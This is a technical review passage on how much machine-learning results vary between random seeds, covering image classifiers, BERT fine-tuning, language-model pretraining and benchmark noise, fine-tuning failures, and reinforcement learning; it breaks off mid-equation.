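Jordan tested the formula on all 511 two-class problems that can be made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The predictions closely matched the measured variation, with an R² of 0.996.

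For k classes and n test images, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk. On CIFAR-10 this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.075 points, half the measured value. The error rate alone does not determine how far the variance exceeds the minimum. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 recipe either by removing 80% of the training images or by removing data augmentation. Both versions averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the version without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs.

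The title of an early version of the study, Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), called the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". The calibration result supports "inevitable", because a recipe whose runs all give the same answers cannot be calibrated if some of those answers are wrong. "Harmless" is true only if the distribution-wise variance is small, which is not the case for every recipe. The version that Jordan presented at ICLR 2024 has a more neutral title.

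### Recipes and test data with real differences between seeds

One exception is the fine-tuning of BERT-large, the larger of the two standard BERT language models. Jordan fine-tuned each model 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. On the 1,725 test examples, the standard deviation across runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The distribution-wise standard deviations, which exclude test-set noise, were 0.21 and 2.08. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives about 0.8 points of test-set noise for both models, so almost all of BERT-large's extra variation comes from real differences in quality between runs.

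Fine-tuning BERT-large several times and keeping the best run, as Dodge and colleagues suggested in 2020, can therefore make sense. It would achieve very little for BERT-base, where the 15% of seeds with the best scores on a separate validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

A high learning rate (the size of the training steps) can also create real differences. Jordan ran 1,000 CIFAR-10 trainings at each of several learning rates, and 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it to 1.0 raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest that does not cause substantial distribution-wise variance.

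The other main exception concerns the test data. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, another image classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet and tested them all on five sets of images. One was the standard ImageNet test set, and another was ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. The other three were deliberately different from the training images.

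| Test set | Images | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | photographs like those used in training | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs of the same kind | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | household objects from unusual angles | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 |

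The same 1,000 networks thus differ very little in true accuracy on ordinary photographs but clearly differ on sketches. A random 50 of them would, on average, include two whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than a percentage point. Accuracy on one unfamiliar kind of image only weakly predicted accuracy on another. Accuracy on sketches had almost no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001) and a modest one with accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which also contains many sketch-like pictures. Jordan does not settle why the networks differ more on shifted data, a question that research on underspecification addresses.

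### Sampling error and seed variance

Published results often come with an error bar, and readers can easily mistake one kind for another. Sampling error is how much a fixed model's score would change on a new set of questions. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Researchers also estimate it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the existing questions, with repeats allowed. Seed variance measures how much the score changes between training runs tested on the same questions. An average 64-epoch classifier has a sampling error of 0.23 points and a standard deviation across seeds of 0.149 points.

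Adding the two variances counts some of the noise twice. If both the training run and the questions are new, the variance of the score is

p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × distribution-wise variance

The sampling variance already includes a run's luck on individual test examples, so only the variance from real differences between runs should be added to it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this gives a combined standard deviation of 0.232 percentage points. Adding the full seed variance instead would count that luck twice and give 0.274.

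The same reasoning gives a rough test for real differences without a record of individual answers. If all runs were equally good, σ on a fixed test set would not normally be larger than the sampling error. A clearly larger σ means that some runs are really better than others on the kind of question in the test set. A smaller σ does not show that the runs are equal, because σ can stay below the sampling error even when there are small real differences.

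### Evidence from language models

Language models only partly fit the pattern of the fully trained image classifiers. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with about 7 billion weights that differed only in their initialization. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, σ was 0.21 points and the sampling error (the paper's 95% margin divided by 1.96) was 0.47, so test-set noise could account for all the variation. But σ exceeded the sampling error on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (0.87 against 0.55), and on the exam questions of MMLU (0.57 against 0.37).

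These larger values suggest that errors are correlated across questions, but they do not necessarily reflect differences in knowledge. The models were still close to guessing on MMLU, and a run that happens to favour one answer letter will get many questions right or wrong together.

Fine-tuning runs show clearer signs of real differences in model quality. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes seed variation and test-set variation as equal in size, but it compares a standard deviation with the full width of a 95% interval. The standard deviations across seeds are 0.62–0.97 points on chrF++, a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference. The intervals are 1.7–2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of only 0.43–0.51. The estimates are rough because each model had only three seeds, but they point to real differences. The gap is wider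 in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on a test with a 95% sampling margin of ±3.4 (a standard error of about 1.7), though one poor run caused most of that spread.

A more direct check is to enlarge the test set, which reduces test-set noise but not real differences between models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested six copies of a speech-recognition model, each fine-tuned with a different seed. For each copy, they calculated the ratio of the highest accent-group error rate to the lowest. They then enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings, with only 51 from the smallest group, to 8,998, with about 1,500 from each group. The bootstrap interval for the ratio became nine times narrower, but the ratio's σ across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

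Most of that spread came from differences in overall accuracy on these recordings, which Ginjala and colleagues found was closely correlated with the accent ratio. The recordings also differed from the audiobooks used for fine-tuning. On unseen audiobook speech, the error rates of all six runs differed by at most 0.04 points. Jordan found the same contrast between photographs and sketches.

Validation loss averages over so many tokens that test-set noise can be negligible. Jordan's estimator also applies here, since its proof does not require right-or-wrong scores. Suppose the loss on each token varies across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, independently of other tokens. Over ten million tokens, the test-set noise would be 0.5/√10,000,000, or about 0.00016 nats. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but probably well below the σ of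 0.003 to 0.008 in the small models described earlier. With a validation set of that size, a lower loss from a lucky seed would mostly carry over to new text of the same kind, unlike the lucky scores on CIFAR-10.

Generated answers add a third source of noise. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so one trained model can give different answers to the same question. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on two contests of only 30 and 40 questions. The upper figures may instead describe the range of scores, because a model that answers each question independently can have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points on 30 questions. One extra correct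 answer out of 30 still changes the score by 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In comparisons between models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, prediction noise was about twice the data noise. Averaging many answers to each question therefore makes such comparisons much more precise.

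However, Wang also counts the training seed as a source of prediction noise, and assumes that this noise would disappear with unlimited test questions. This assumption is reasonable for answer sampling, because the model draws each answer separately. But a training seed affects all the answers at once, so its effect disappears only if runs with different seeds are equally good. That is nearly true of the 64-epoch image classifiers but false for BERT-large.

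Repeated evaluations of one trained model are a poor guide to what another training run would give. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains language models on hard problems, results varied roughly fifty times as much between training seeds as between evaluations of one model. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the two kinds of variation were similar in size, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points over repeated evaluations. The term "seed variance" can refer to either kind. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, uses it for variation across three evaluations of the same model and warns that these figures, all below 0.5 points, cannot be used to judge whether two models differ.

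## How much pretraining results vary between seeds

Pretraining is the most expensive stage of training to repeat, so most measurements of its variance come from small models, with three to ten runs of each recipe. In stable runs, the final validation loss usually differs between seeds by less than 0.01 nats. Benchmark scores vary more, and the answers to individual questions vary a great deal. A few runs fail, and a standard deviation describes those poorly.

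### Validation loss

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in small test models for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. They trained a model with about 50 million weights on 6 billion tokens five times, changing the initialization and the data order each time. At the best settings, the standard deviation of the loss (σ) was 0.0027 nats. If the losses are normally distributed, five runs give a 95% interval for σ of about 0.0016 to 0.0078 nats.

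Ajroldi and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the noise caused by their finite validation set, which reduced σ only slightly, to 0.00267. Even this correction is probably too large. They used the sampling error of a single model's loss, 0.00063, but all five models share most of that error because they were evaluated on the same validation text. If the text is hard, all five losses rise together and the spread between them hardly changes. Nearly all of the measured spread therefore reflects real differences between the models.

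The spread was up to three times as large at higher learning rates or with smaller batches, probably because both make training noisier. Even a small spread can change which settings look best. In a separate test with four seeds, the batch size with the lowest loss was 32 sequences for some seeds and 64 for others. Ajroldi and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting a smooth surface to the losses from all the settings and taking its lowest point. That cut the standard deviation of the chosen batch size from 18 to 7.

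Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated much larger runs in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*. They tested whether training improves when groups of rows in each weight matrix must stay at right angles to one another. Their control method, sphere optimization, trains the direction and length of each row separately and leaves the angles between rows free. They ran nearly every recipe three times. In most of these runs, the seed set both the initialization and where in the stream of training text the run began, so the runs saw mostly the same text but at different steps.

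| Study | Weights | Training tokens | Runs per recipe | What varied | σ of the loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M | 6B | 5 | initialization, data order | 0.0027 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360M | 14.4B | 3 | initialization, starting point in the data | 0.0004–0.0014 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360M | 55.4B | 3 | initialization, starting point in the data | 0.0004–0.0007 |
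| Hu and colleagues | 1.3B | 50.9B | 3 | initialization, starting point in the data | 0.0001–0.0005 |
| Hu and colleagues | 3.1B | 125.4B | 3 | initialization, starting point in the data | about 0.0004 (estimated) |

The ranges cover several training methods. The lowest values are probably underestimates, because three runs can easily fall close together by chance. The 95% interval for a σ estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

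The value for the largest model is a reconstruction from the paper's 95% intervals for the difference between two methods. With three pairs of runs, the half-width of such an interval is

4.30 × s/√3

where s is the standard deviation of the three differences. Sphere optimization beat Muon, for example, by 0.0120 ± 0.0018, which gives s ≈ 0.0007. If the two runs in a pair share no luck, σ is s/√2, or about 0.0005. Averaging the variances from four such comparisons gives about 0.0004. The assumption seems reasonable for the smaller models. In one set of 360-million-weight runs, the seed with the highest loss under the control method had the lowest loss under another method.

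All these figures are for text from the same source as the training data. When Hu and colleagues tested their 360-million-weight models on other kinds of text, the results varied far more between seeds. The models had trained on C4, a collection of web pages that leaves out every page containing a curly bracket and therefore has little computer code or mathematical typesetting. Three runs of the control method differed by at most 0.0016 nats on C4, by 0.009 on another web collection, by 0.078 on program code, and by 0.100 on scientific papers.

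Longer training did not reliably reduce these differences. After nearly four times as many tokens, the spread was 0.106 on code and 0.059 on scientific papers. Three seeds were too few to show which training method was better on such text, although they were enough to show a clear difference on C4. The noise floor for a forecast of validation loss can therefore be dozens of times higher if the validation text is unlike the training text.

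### Benchmark scores

Madaan and colleagues did the largest repeated runs among these studies. They pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models from different initializations, each on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order. They saved 21 checkpoints of each run, calculated the standard deviation across the ten models at each checkpoint, and averaged these standard deviations. They also give the standard deviation for the final models alone.

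| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score (%) | σ, average over training (points) | σ, final models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 46.7 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| MMLU, standard format (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
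| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 1.75 |

The final σ is more relevant to forecasting the finished model, but it is a rougher estimate because it comes from one set of ten scores. On HumanEval, it is much higher than the average σ, probably because early checkpoints solve almost no problems and have little room to differ. A σ of 1.75 points is about three of the 164 problems. With that σ, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 2.5 points about a third of the time.

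The two MMLU rows use the same questions. In the standard format, the prompt lists four lettered answers and the model chooses a letter. After 210 billion tokens, the models still scored close to the 25% expected from guessing in this format. In the cloze format, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The cloze format raised the average score and cut σ by more than half. It also made progress visible during training. The rank correlation between score and training time, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint, was 0.95 for the cloze format and 0.09 for the standard one.

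The cloze format's advantage disappeared when Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model for longer. The model's score in the standard format jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its cloze score. They still recommend the cloze format for small experiments because the two scores are closely correlated among fully trained large models.

Madaan and colleagues also replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous measures, such as the probability that a model gives to an answer. These measures reflect small changes in the model even when its chosen answer stays the same. On HumanEval, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, rose from 7 to 124. But this ratio can be high even when a benchmark has no useful signal. It was 348 for the continuous version of standard MMLU, where the models gave the correct answer a probability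 of 0.2511, hardly better than guessing. A benchmark is useful for comparing recipes only if a real improvement changes the score by more than the noise.

The way scores change during training is better evidence for continuous measures. Switching to a continuous measure raised the rank correlation between score and training time from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, and from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA, a test with only 100 questions. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the switch lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.30, so a continuous measure is not always better.

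Allen-Zhu is much more pessimistic about pretraining noise. The models in that study had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic comparisons of network architectures. Scores differed between seeds by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and by 1 to 3 points on most other multiple-choice tests. The differences reached 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, two tests that require finding a fact in a supplied text. Allen-Zhu concludes that experiments of this size cannot reliably distinguish most architectures.

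The results disagree partly because Allen-Zhu reports the gap between high and low scores, while Madaan and colleagues report a standard deviation. In ten draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about three standard deviations. Madaan and colleagues' standard deviations for PIQA, SIQA and ARC-Challenge therefore correspond to gaps of about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.5 points, all within Allen-Zhu's range of 1 to 3. On HellaSwag the expected gap is only about 0.6 points, so the larger models do seem to vary less between seeds on that benchmark.

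The choice of tests explains more of the difference. The 8- and 9-point swings come from tests where one skill, copying the right detail out of a text, affects nearly every question. Runs that learn this skill better will gain on many questions at once, which would produce swings of this kind, and a longer test would not average them out. Allen-Zhu does not test this explanation. The source of randomness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Allen-Zhu found similar swings when only the initialization varied.

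Madaan and colleagues mainly compare σ with the 95% sampling interval of a single model's score, which is usually much wider. Allen-Zhu compares seed noise with the differences between architectures, which are often around 2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a σ of 0.87 points is small beside a sampling interval of ±2.7 points. But the difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so an apparent gain of 2 points could easily be luck. Madaan and colleagues likewise recommend using seed variance rather than the sampling interval to choose between training datasets.

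Allen-Zhu draws some conclusions from the 1.3-billion-weight runs, where the gaps are larger than the differences between seeds. Linear models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size, did clearly worse than standard transformers at finding facts in a text. In Allen-Zhu's preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion training tokens, several differences between architectures that had been hard to see became clear. Larger experiments can therefore give clearer answers even if the noise stays the same, because the differences between recipes may grow.

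### Answers and predictions

Like Jordan's image classifiers, language models from the same recipe can have similar scores but answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues studied ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which differed in both initialization and data order. They trained nine at each size on about 300 billion tokens and took the tenth from Pythia, an earlier set of models trained in the same way. They measured how often each model chose the same multiple-choice answers as the model with seed 0, using Cohen's κ:

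κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means that two models always choose the same answer, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. The models ended at about 0.5. With four answers to choose from and a chance agreement of 25%, two runs of the same recipe would agree on about 62.5% of questions and differ on about 37.5%.

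Agreement reached about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early models agreed because they all gave the same wrong answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, traced the same process in the models' predictions of the next token. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that each pair of models gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

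KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. If there were only two possible tokens, and one model gave them probabilities of 60% and 40% while the other gave each 50%, the divergence would be 0.020 nats. Averaged over many passages, it changed in four phases:

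1. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changes.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each token is. They all learn the same frequencies, so their predictions become much more alike.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models begin to use the context of each token, and their predictions move apart sharply.
4. After about step 2,000, the predictions slowly become more alike again in the larger models. In the smallest models they hardly do, and these models end about as far apart as they began.

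During the third phase, the models improve while becoming less alike. This is possible because they begin the phase with nearly the same predictions, which depend mostly on how common each token is. Each model can then get closer to the true probabilities by learning different clues from the context. One may first learn which words follow a name while another learns how quotations end, so their predictions differ on most passages even though both losses fall.

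By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training began. Because frequent tokens make up so much of ordinary text, a small spread in average loss can hide large differences between models on rare words.

Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of test text, and they warn that gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases. But they found the last two phases again in a set of BERT models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides.

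### Loss spikes and failed runs

Some runs end far from the others. Two of the fifty models van der Wal and colleagues studied, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model, had unusually low final scores. These were also the only two runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. After a spike, a run may recover, finish with a worse model, or diverge, meaning the loss never returns to a useful level.

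Two of the ten runs at the largest size failed, so the 95% interval for the failure rate at that size runs from about 3% to 56%. None of the other forty runs failed. If all fifty runs were equally likely to fail, both failures would occur at the largest size only about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the largest model was less stable, and it may apply only to this recipe.

To look for early warning signs, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, including their average size and how strongly the weight matrices stretch their inputs. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states based on these statistics. Stable runs passed through five states in order. The two failed runs entered the third state too early, never moved from it to the fourth, and later returned to earlier states. These departures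 began long before the benchmark scores fell.

The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state predicted the final scores of the 410-million-weight models with an R² of 0.99, but that figure depends heavily on the two failed runs. For the 160-million-weight models, none of which failed, R² was 0.03. The method can identify a breakdown, but it is little use for predicting the small chance differences between healthy runs.

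So far, nobody can forecast early in training which of these runs will fail. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, and stopping a bad run at that point would save only 16% of its training steps. Someone who already knows which runs failed can see early signs of it, but nobody has shown in these models that those signs can be distinguished from harmless variation in time.

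Hu and colleagues had a training run fail in a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights. The variant they were training forced the rows of each weight matrix into large groups at right angles and added an extra matrix to restore some of the lost flexibility. Two seeds finished with an average loss of 2.258, but the third diverged about two-thirds of the way through. At half the learning rate, the third seed finished normally with a slightly higher loss of 2.268.

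A forecast for a recipe that fails on some seeds has to include the probability of failure, which the average over the successful seeds leaves out. Engineers who notice a spike in the loss can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data or a lower learning rate. The result then depends on their decisions as well as on the seed, and the original recipe no longer fully specifies the run.

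### Whether variance shrinks with scale

The loss seems to vary less in larger models, but the best evidence covers only a small range of sizes. Comparisons across studies are unreliable because the studies differ in much besides model size. The 300-million-weight model in *Pre-training under infinite compute* had a σ of 0.0082, several times that of the 360-million-weight models of Hu and colleagues. It trained on 200 million tokens repeated 16 times, while theirs trained on at least 14.4 billion tokens. The amount of data, the batch size and the learning rate can evidently matter as much as the number of weights.

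A fairer test keeps the method and the ratio of data to weights the same. Hu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with three methods on the same mixture of text, using 40 tokens per weight. Averaging the variances over the three methods gives a σ of 0.0013 for the models with 360 million weights and 0.0003 for those with 1.3 billion, so the larger models varied about a quarter as much. Because there were so few seeds, the 95% interval for the ratio of the smaller models' σ to the larger models' is wide, about 1.5 to 9. It is fairly clear that the larger models varied less, but not by how much.

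When σ is estimated from the intervals for differences between methods, it drops less as models grow, with no sign of a further drop beyond 1.3 billion weights. Repeating the calculation used above for the 3.1-billion-weight models, with the same four comparisons at each size, gives a σ of about 0.0009 at 360 million weights and about 0.0004 at both 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion. These estimates are rougher than you would expect from the number of runs, because all four comparisons at a given size use the same three control runs.

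Longer training may also reduce variance. Hu and colleagues trained models with 360 million weights for several lengths using three methods, and σ fell from about 0.0012 at 14.4 billion tokens to 0.0006 at 55.4 billion. However, the starting points in the data were also closer together in the longer runs, which may explain some of the fall.

These differences are equivalent to small changes in the amount of training. Doubling the training of the 360-million-weight control model from 14.4 billion tokens lowered its loss by 0.062, so a σ of 0.0009 is equivalent to about 1% more training. Doubling the training of the 1.3-billion-weight model lowered its loss by 0.045, so a σ of 0.0004 is equivalent to about 0.6% more. Even a forecast that exactly matched the recipe's mean loss would be off by the equivalent of roughly 1% of the training.

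Lower variance makes large differences between recipes easier to detect, but small ones can shrink just as quickly. Sphere optimization's lead over Muon stayed at 0.012 to 0.013 at all three sizes, so it became clearer as σ fell. But the penalty for keeping groups of 32 rows at right angles fell from 0.0052 to 0.0019 and then to 0.0008. At the largest size, its 95% interval was ±0.0009, so three seeds were no longer enough to distinguish it from zero.

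Predictions from different seeds also become more similar as models get larger, at least up to 410 million weights. In the study by Fehlauer and colleagues, the larger models' predictions came closer together late in training than the smaller models' did. The five seeds in the study included seed 3, one of the two 410-million-weight runs that failed. Including it probably made the largest models look less alike than they otherwise would have.

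There is less reason to expect benchmark scores to become steadier as models grow. HumanEval has 164 problems regardless of model size, and test-set noise remains as long as one run solves some problems that another misses. Madaan and colleagues found that the variance between seeds stayed roughly constant as scores improved during training. The variance should fall on a test where nearly every run gets a perfect score, but such a test no longer helps to compare models.

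The main gap in the evidence is at the scale of the largest commercial models. Each 7-billion-weight run by Madaan and colleagues took about 9 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, over a thousand times as many. None of the studies described here includes repeated runs of that size. Hu and colleagues say that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon even for models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and they cite two recent comparisons that used a single run for each method.

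If the trend in loss continues, the loss of a stable frontier run would vary between seeds with a σ of less than 0.001 nats on text like its training data. This estimate extrapolates over a more than thousandfold increase in computation, and the trend already seems to flatten between 1.3 and 3.1 billion weights. It also excludes spikes and hardware faults, and we can't tell how often those happen from a few small runs. Even after ten frontier runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in four.

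## How much fine-tuning and reinforcement learning results vary between seeds

Benchmark scores vary over a much wider range after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than after pretraining. σ has ranged from 0.06 to 17 points of accuracy in repeated fine-tuning runs, depending on task and settings, and from 0.2 to 8 points in reinforcement learning of language models. The largest values probably come from failed runs, or from a change in one behaviour, such as the model's default answer, that affected many questions at once.

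### Sources of extra noise

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a pretrained network, and Kwok and colleagues found such networks much less sensitive to small disturbances than randomly initialized ones. But these later stages are also short. The pretraining runs of van der Wal and colleagues took 143,000 steps. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned models to reason in Greek in about 1,850 steps, one pass over 59,107 examples in batches of 32. The reinforcement learning runs in *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made only 32 updates. A short run gives the effects of individual batches less time to average out. Among Jordan's image classifiers, the real differences between seeds were far larger after 4 epochs than after 64.

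Fine-tuning often adds new, randomly initialized weights. To turn BERT into a classifier, for example, engineers add a new output layer. The random weights in that layer shape the gradients that reach the pretrained layers below, so the first updates to those layers depend partly on chance.

LoRA adds another source of randomness. It trains two small matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to a pretrained weight matrix. A starts with random values, while B starts at zero so that the model's output is unchanged at first. In the Greek study, A had 32 rows, so early in training the change to each adapted matrix's output could depend on only 32 random combinations of its inputs.

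In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the training data, because the model generates the attempts it learns from.

### Failed runs in BERT and its successors

For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying only the initialization of the new output layer and the data order. The two sources contributed about equally to the variance. On a given task, some initializations and some data orders did consistently better than others. Some initializations did well on several tasks, which suggests that they made training easier in general. In the 300-million-weight pretraining experiment, by contrast, most of the variation seemed to come from particular combinations of initialization and data order.

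In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow examined failed fine-tuning runs. Other researchers had blamed such failures on small datasets or on catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the model learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues found neither explanation sufficient and identified two separate problems.

One cause of the failed runs was an optimization problem. Early in these runs, the gradients became so small as they passed down through the network that most layers hardly changed, and the model never learned the task. Training for longer, with a low learning rate and a correction that stops the optimizer from taking oversized first steps, made such failures much rarer.

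The other problem was that runs with almost the same performance on the training data had very different accuracy on held-out data. This variation is harder to remove because a run that has fitted its training data has no optimization fault to fix. It may partly explain why Jordan still found large real differences between BERT-large runs.

Some fine-tuning runs still fail. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two models with ten seeds on each of 12 language tasks. They trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, and used LoRA on Llama 3.2, a newer model with 3 billion weights. They call their measure of spread "variance", but their formula gives a standard deviation. The table shows some of the results.

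| Task | RoBERTa-large, mean accuracy (%) | RoBERTa-large, σ (points) | Llama 3.2, mean accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2, σ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 | 0.06 | 89.4 | 0.09 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?), GLUE version | 85.0 | 1.48 | 85.9 | 3.34 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 72.9 | 16.67 | 68.7 | 2.77 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 76.5 | 13.30 | 80.1 | 0.57 |
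| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.0 | 16.83 | 84.2 | 5.17 |

RTE appears twice because two benchmark collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE, include the same examples. RoBERTa's σ was still 11 times as large in one version as in the other. Both versions have the same amount of data, so the difference must come from the training settings or from how the program presented the examples.

A mean of 72.9 with a σ of 16.67 suggests that the scores are bimodal. Bui and colleagues do not list the individual scores, but six runs at 86% and four at 53%, close to guessing, would give a mean of 72.8 and a σ of 16.2. The agreement between runs is also consistent with this split. If the failed runs always gave the more common answer and the successful runs agreed with one another as often as in the GLUE version, two runs chosen at random would agree on about 72% of the questions. The measured figure was 70%.

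Across the tasks, the correlation between RoBERTa's σ and training set size was only −0.39, which could easily be due to chance with a dozen tasks. MultiRC has a fairly large training set but a σ of 13.30. More data may still help, but these results support Mosbach and colleagues' view that a small dataset is not enough to explain instability.

Llama's scores varied less than RoBERTa's on 10 of the 12 tasks. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits the variation because it trains only about 2.3 million weights, but they also mention Llama's different design, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The models differed less in how often their runs agreed on individual answers. Averaged over the tasks, two Llama runs agreed on 89% of answers and two RoBERTa runs on 86%, and the RoBERTa runs agreed more often on four of the 12 tasks.

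### A swing of 7.7 points in Greek reasoning

Runs in the Greek study varied widely even with LoRA. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion weights, three times with the same data and settings. On 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The scores spanned 7.7 points, while every effect of data or recipe that the team had measured was under 7 points.

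With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of a real difference. The team had to withdraw five conclusions. One effect on accuracy held up, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. It was no larger than some of the others, but it was based on 15 separately trained models instead of one run of each recipe.

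Most of the variation came from the logic questions, where the model must label a statement true, false or unknown. The logic score was 56.2 and 54.0 in the two better runs and 35.6 in the other. In one case where only the seed changed, the share of true statements that the model identified as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two kinds of statement stayed the same. With the new seed, the model answered "unknown" where it had answered "true" before.

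A 67.4-point fall on one of three kinds of statement lowers the logic score by 22.5 points and the three-subject average by 7.5. One change in the model's default answer could therefore account for almost all of the swing, without any loss of reasoning ability. The weakest run also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

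The language of the reasoning hardly changed between seeds. None of the original model's 1,000 written chains of reasoning were in Greek, while the typical chain from each of the three fine-tuned models was entirely in Greek. That measure was at its maximum and had little room to vary, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence. The fine-tuned models' median lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words, which vary at least as much in percentage terms as the accuracy scores. But the original model used 1,010 words, so fine-tuning shortened the reasoning by more than 40 times the range between seeds. For accuracy, the effects under study were smaller than the range between seeds.

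### How early luck feeds back in reinforcement learning

Many current methods for training language models by reinforcement learning have the model attempt each problem several times and compare each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 77% with 5 attempts, the number used in the runs of Hu, Lee and colleagues, and 44% with 16. Two runs that start from the same model can therefore learn from different problems in their first few updates.

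A run that does find a solution becomes more likely to find it again, which produces more successful attempts to learn from. Hu, Lee and colleagues analyse an idealized form of this process, without sampling noise. If A is the probability of a correct answer to one question and t is the amount of training, then

dA/dt = A(1 − A)

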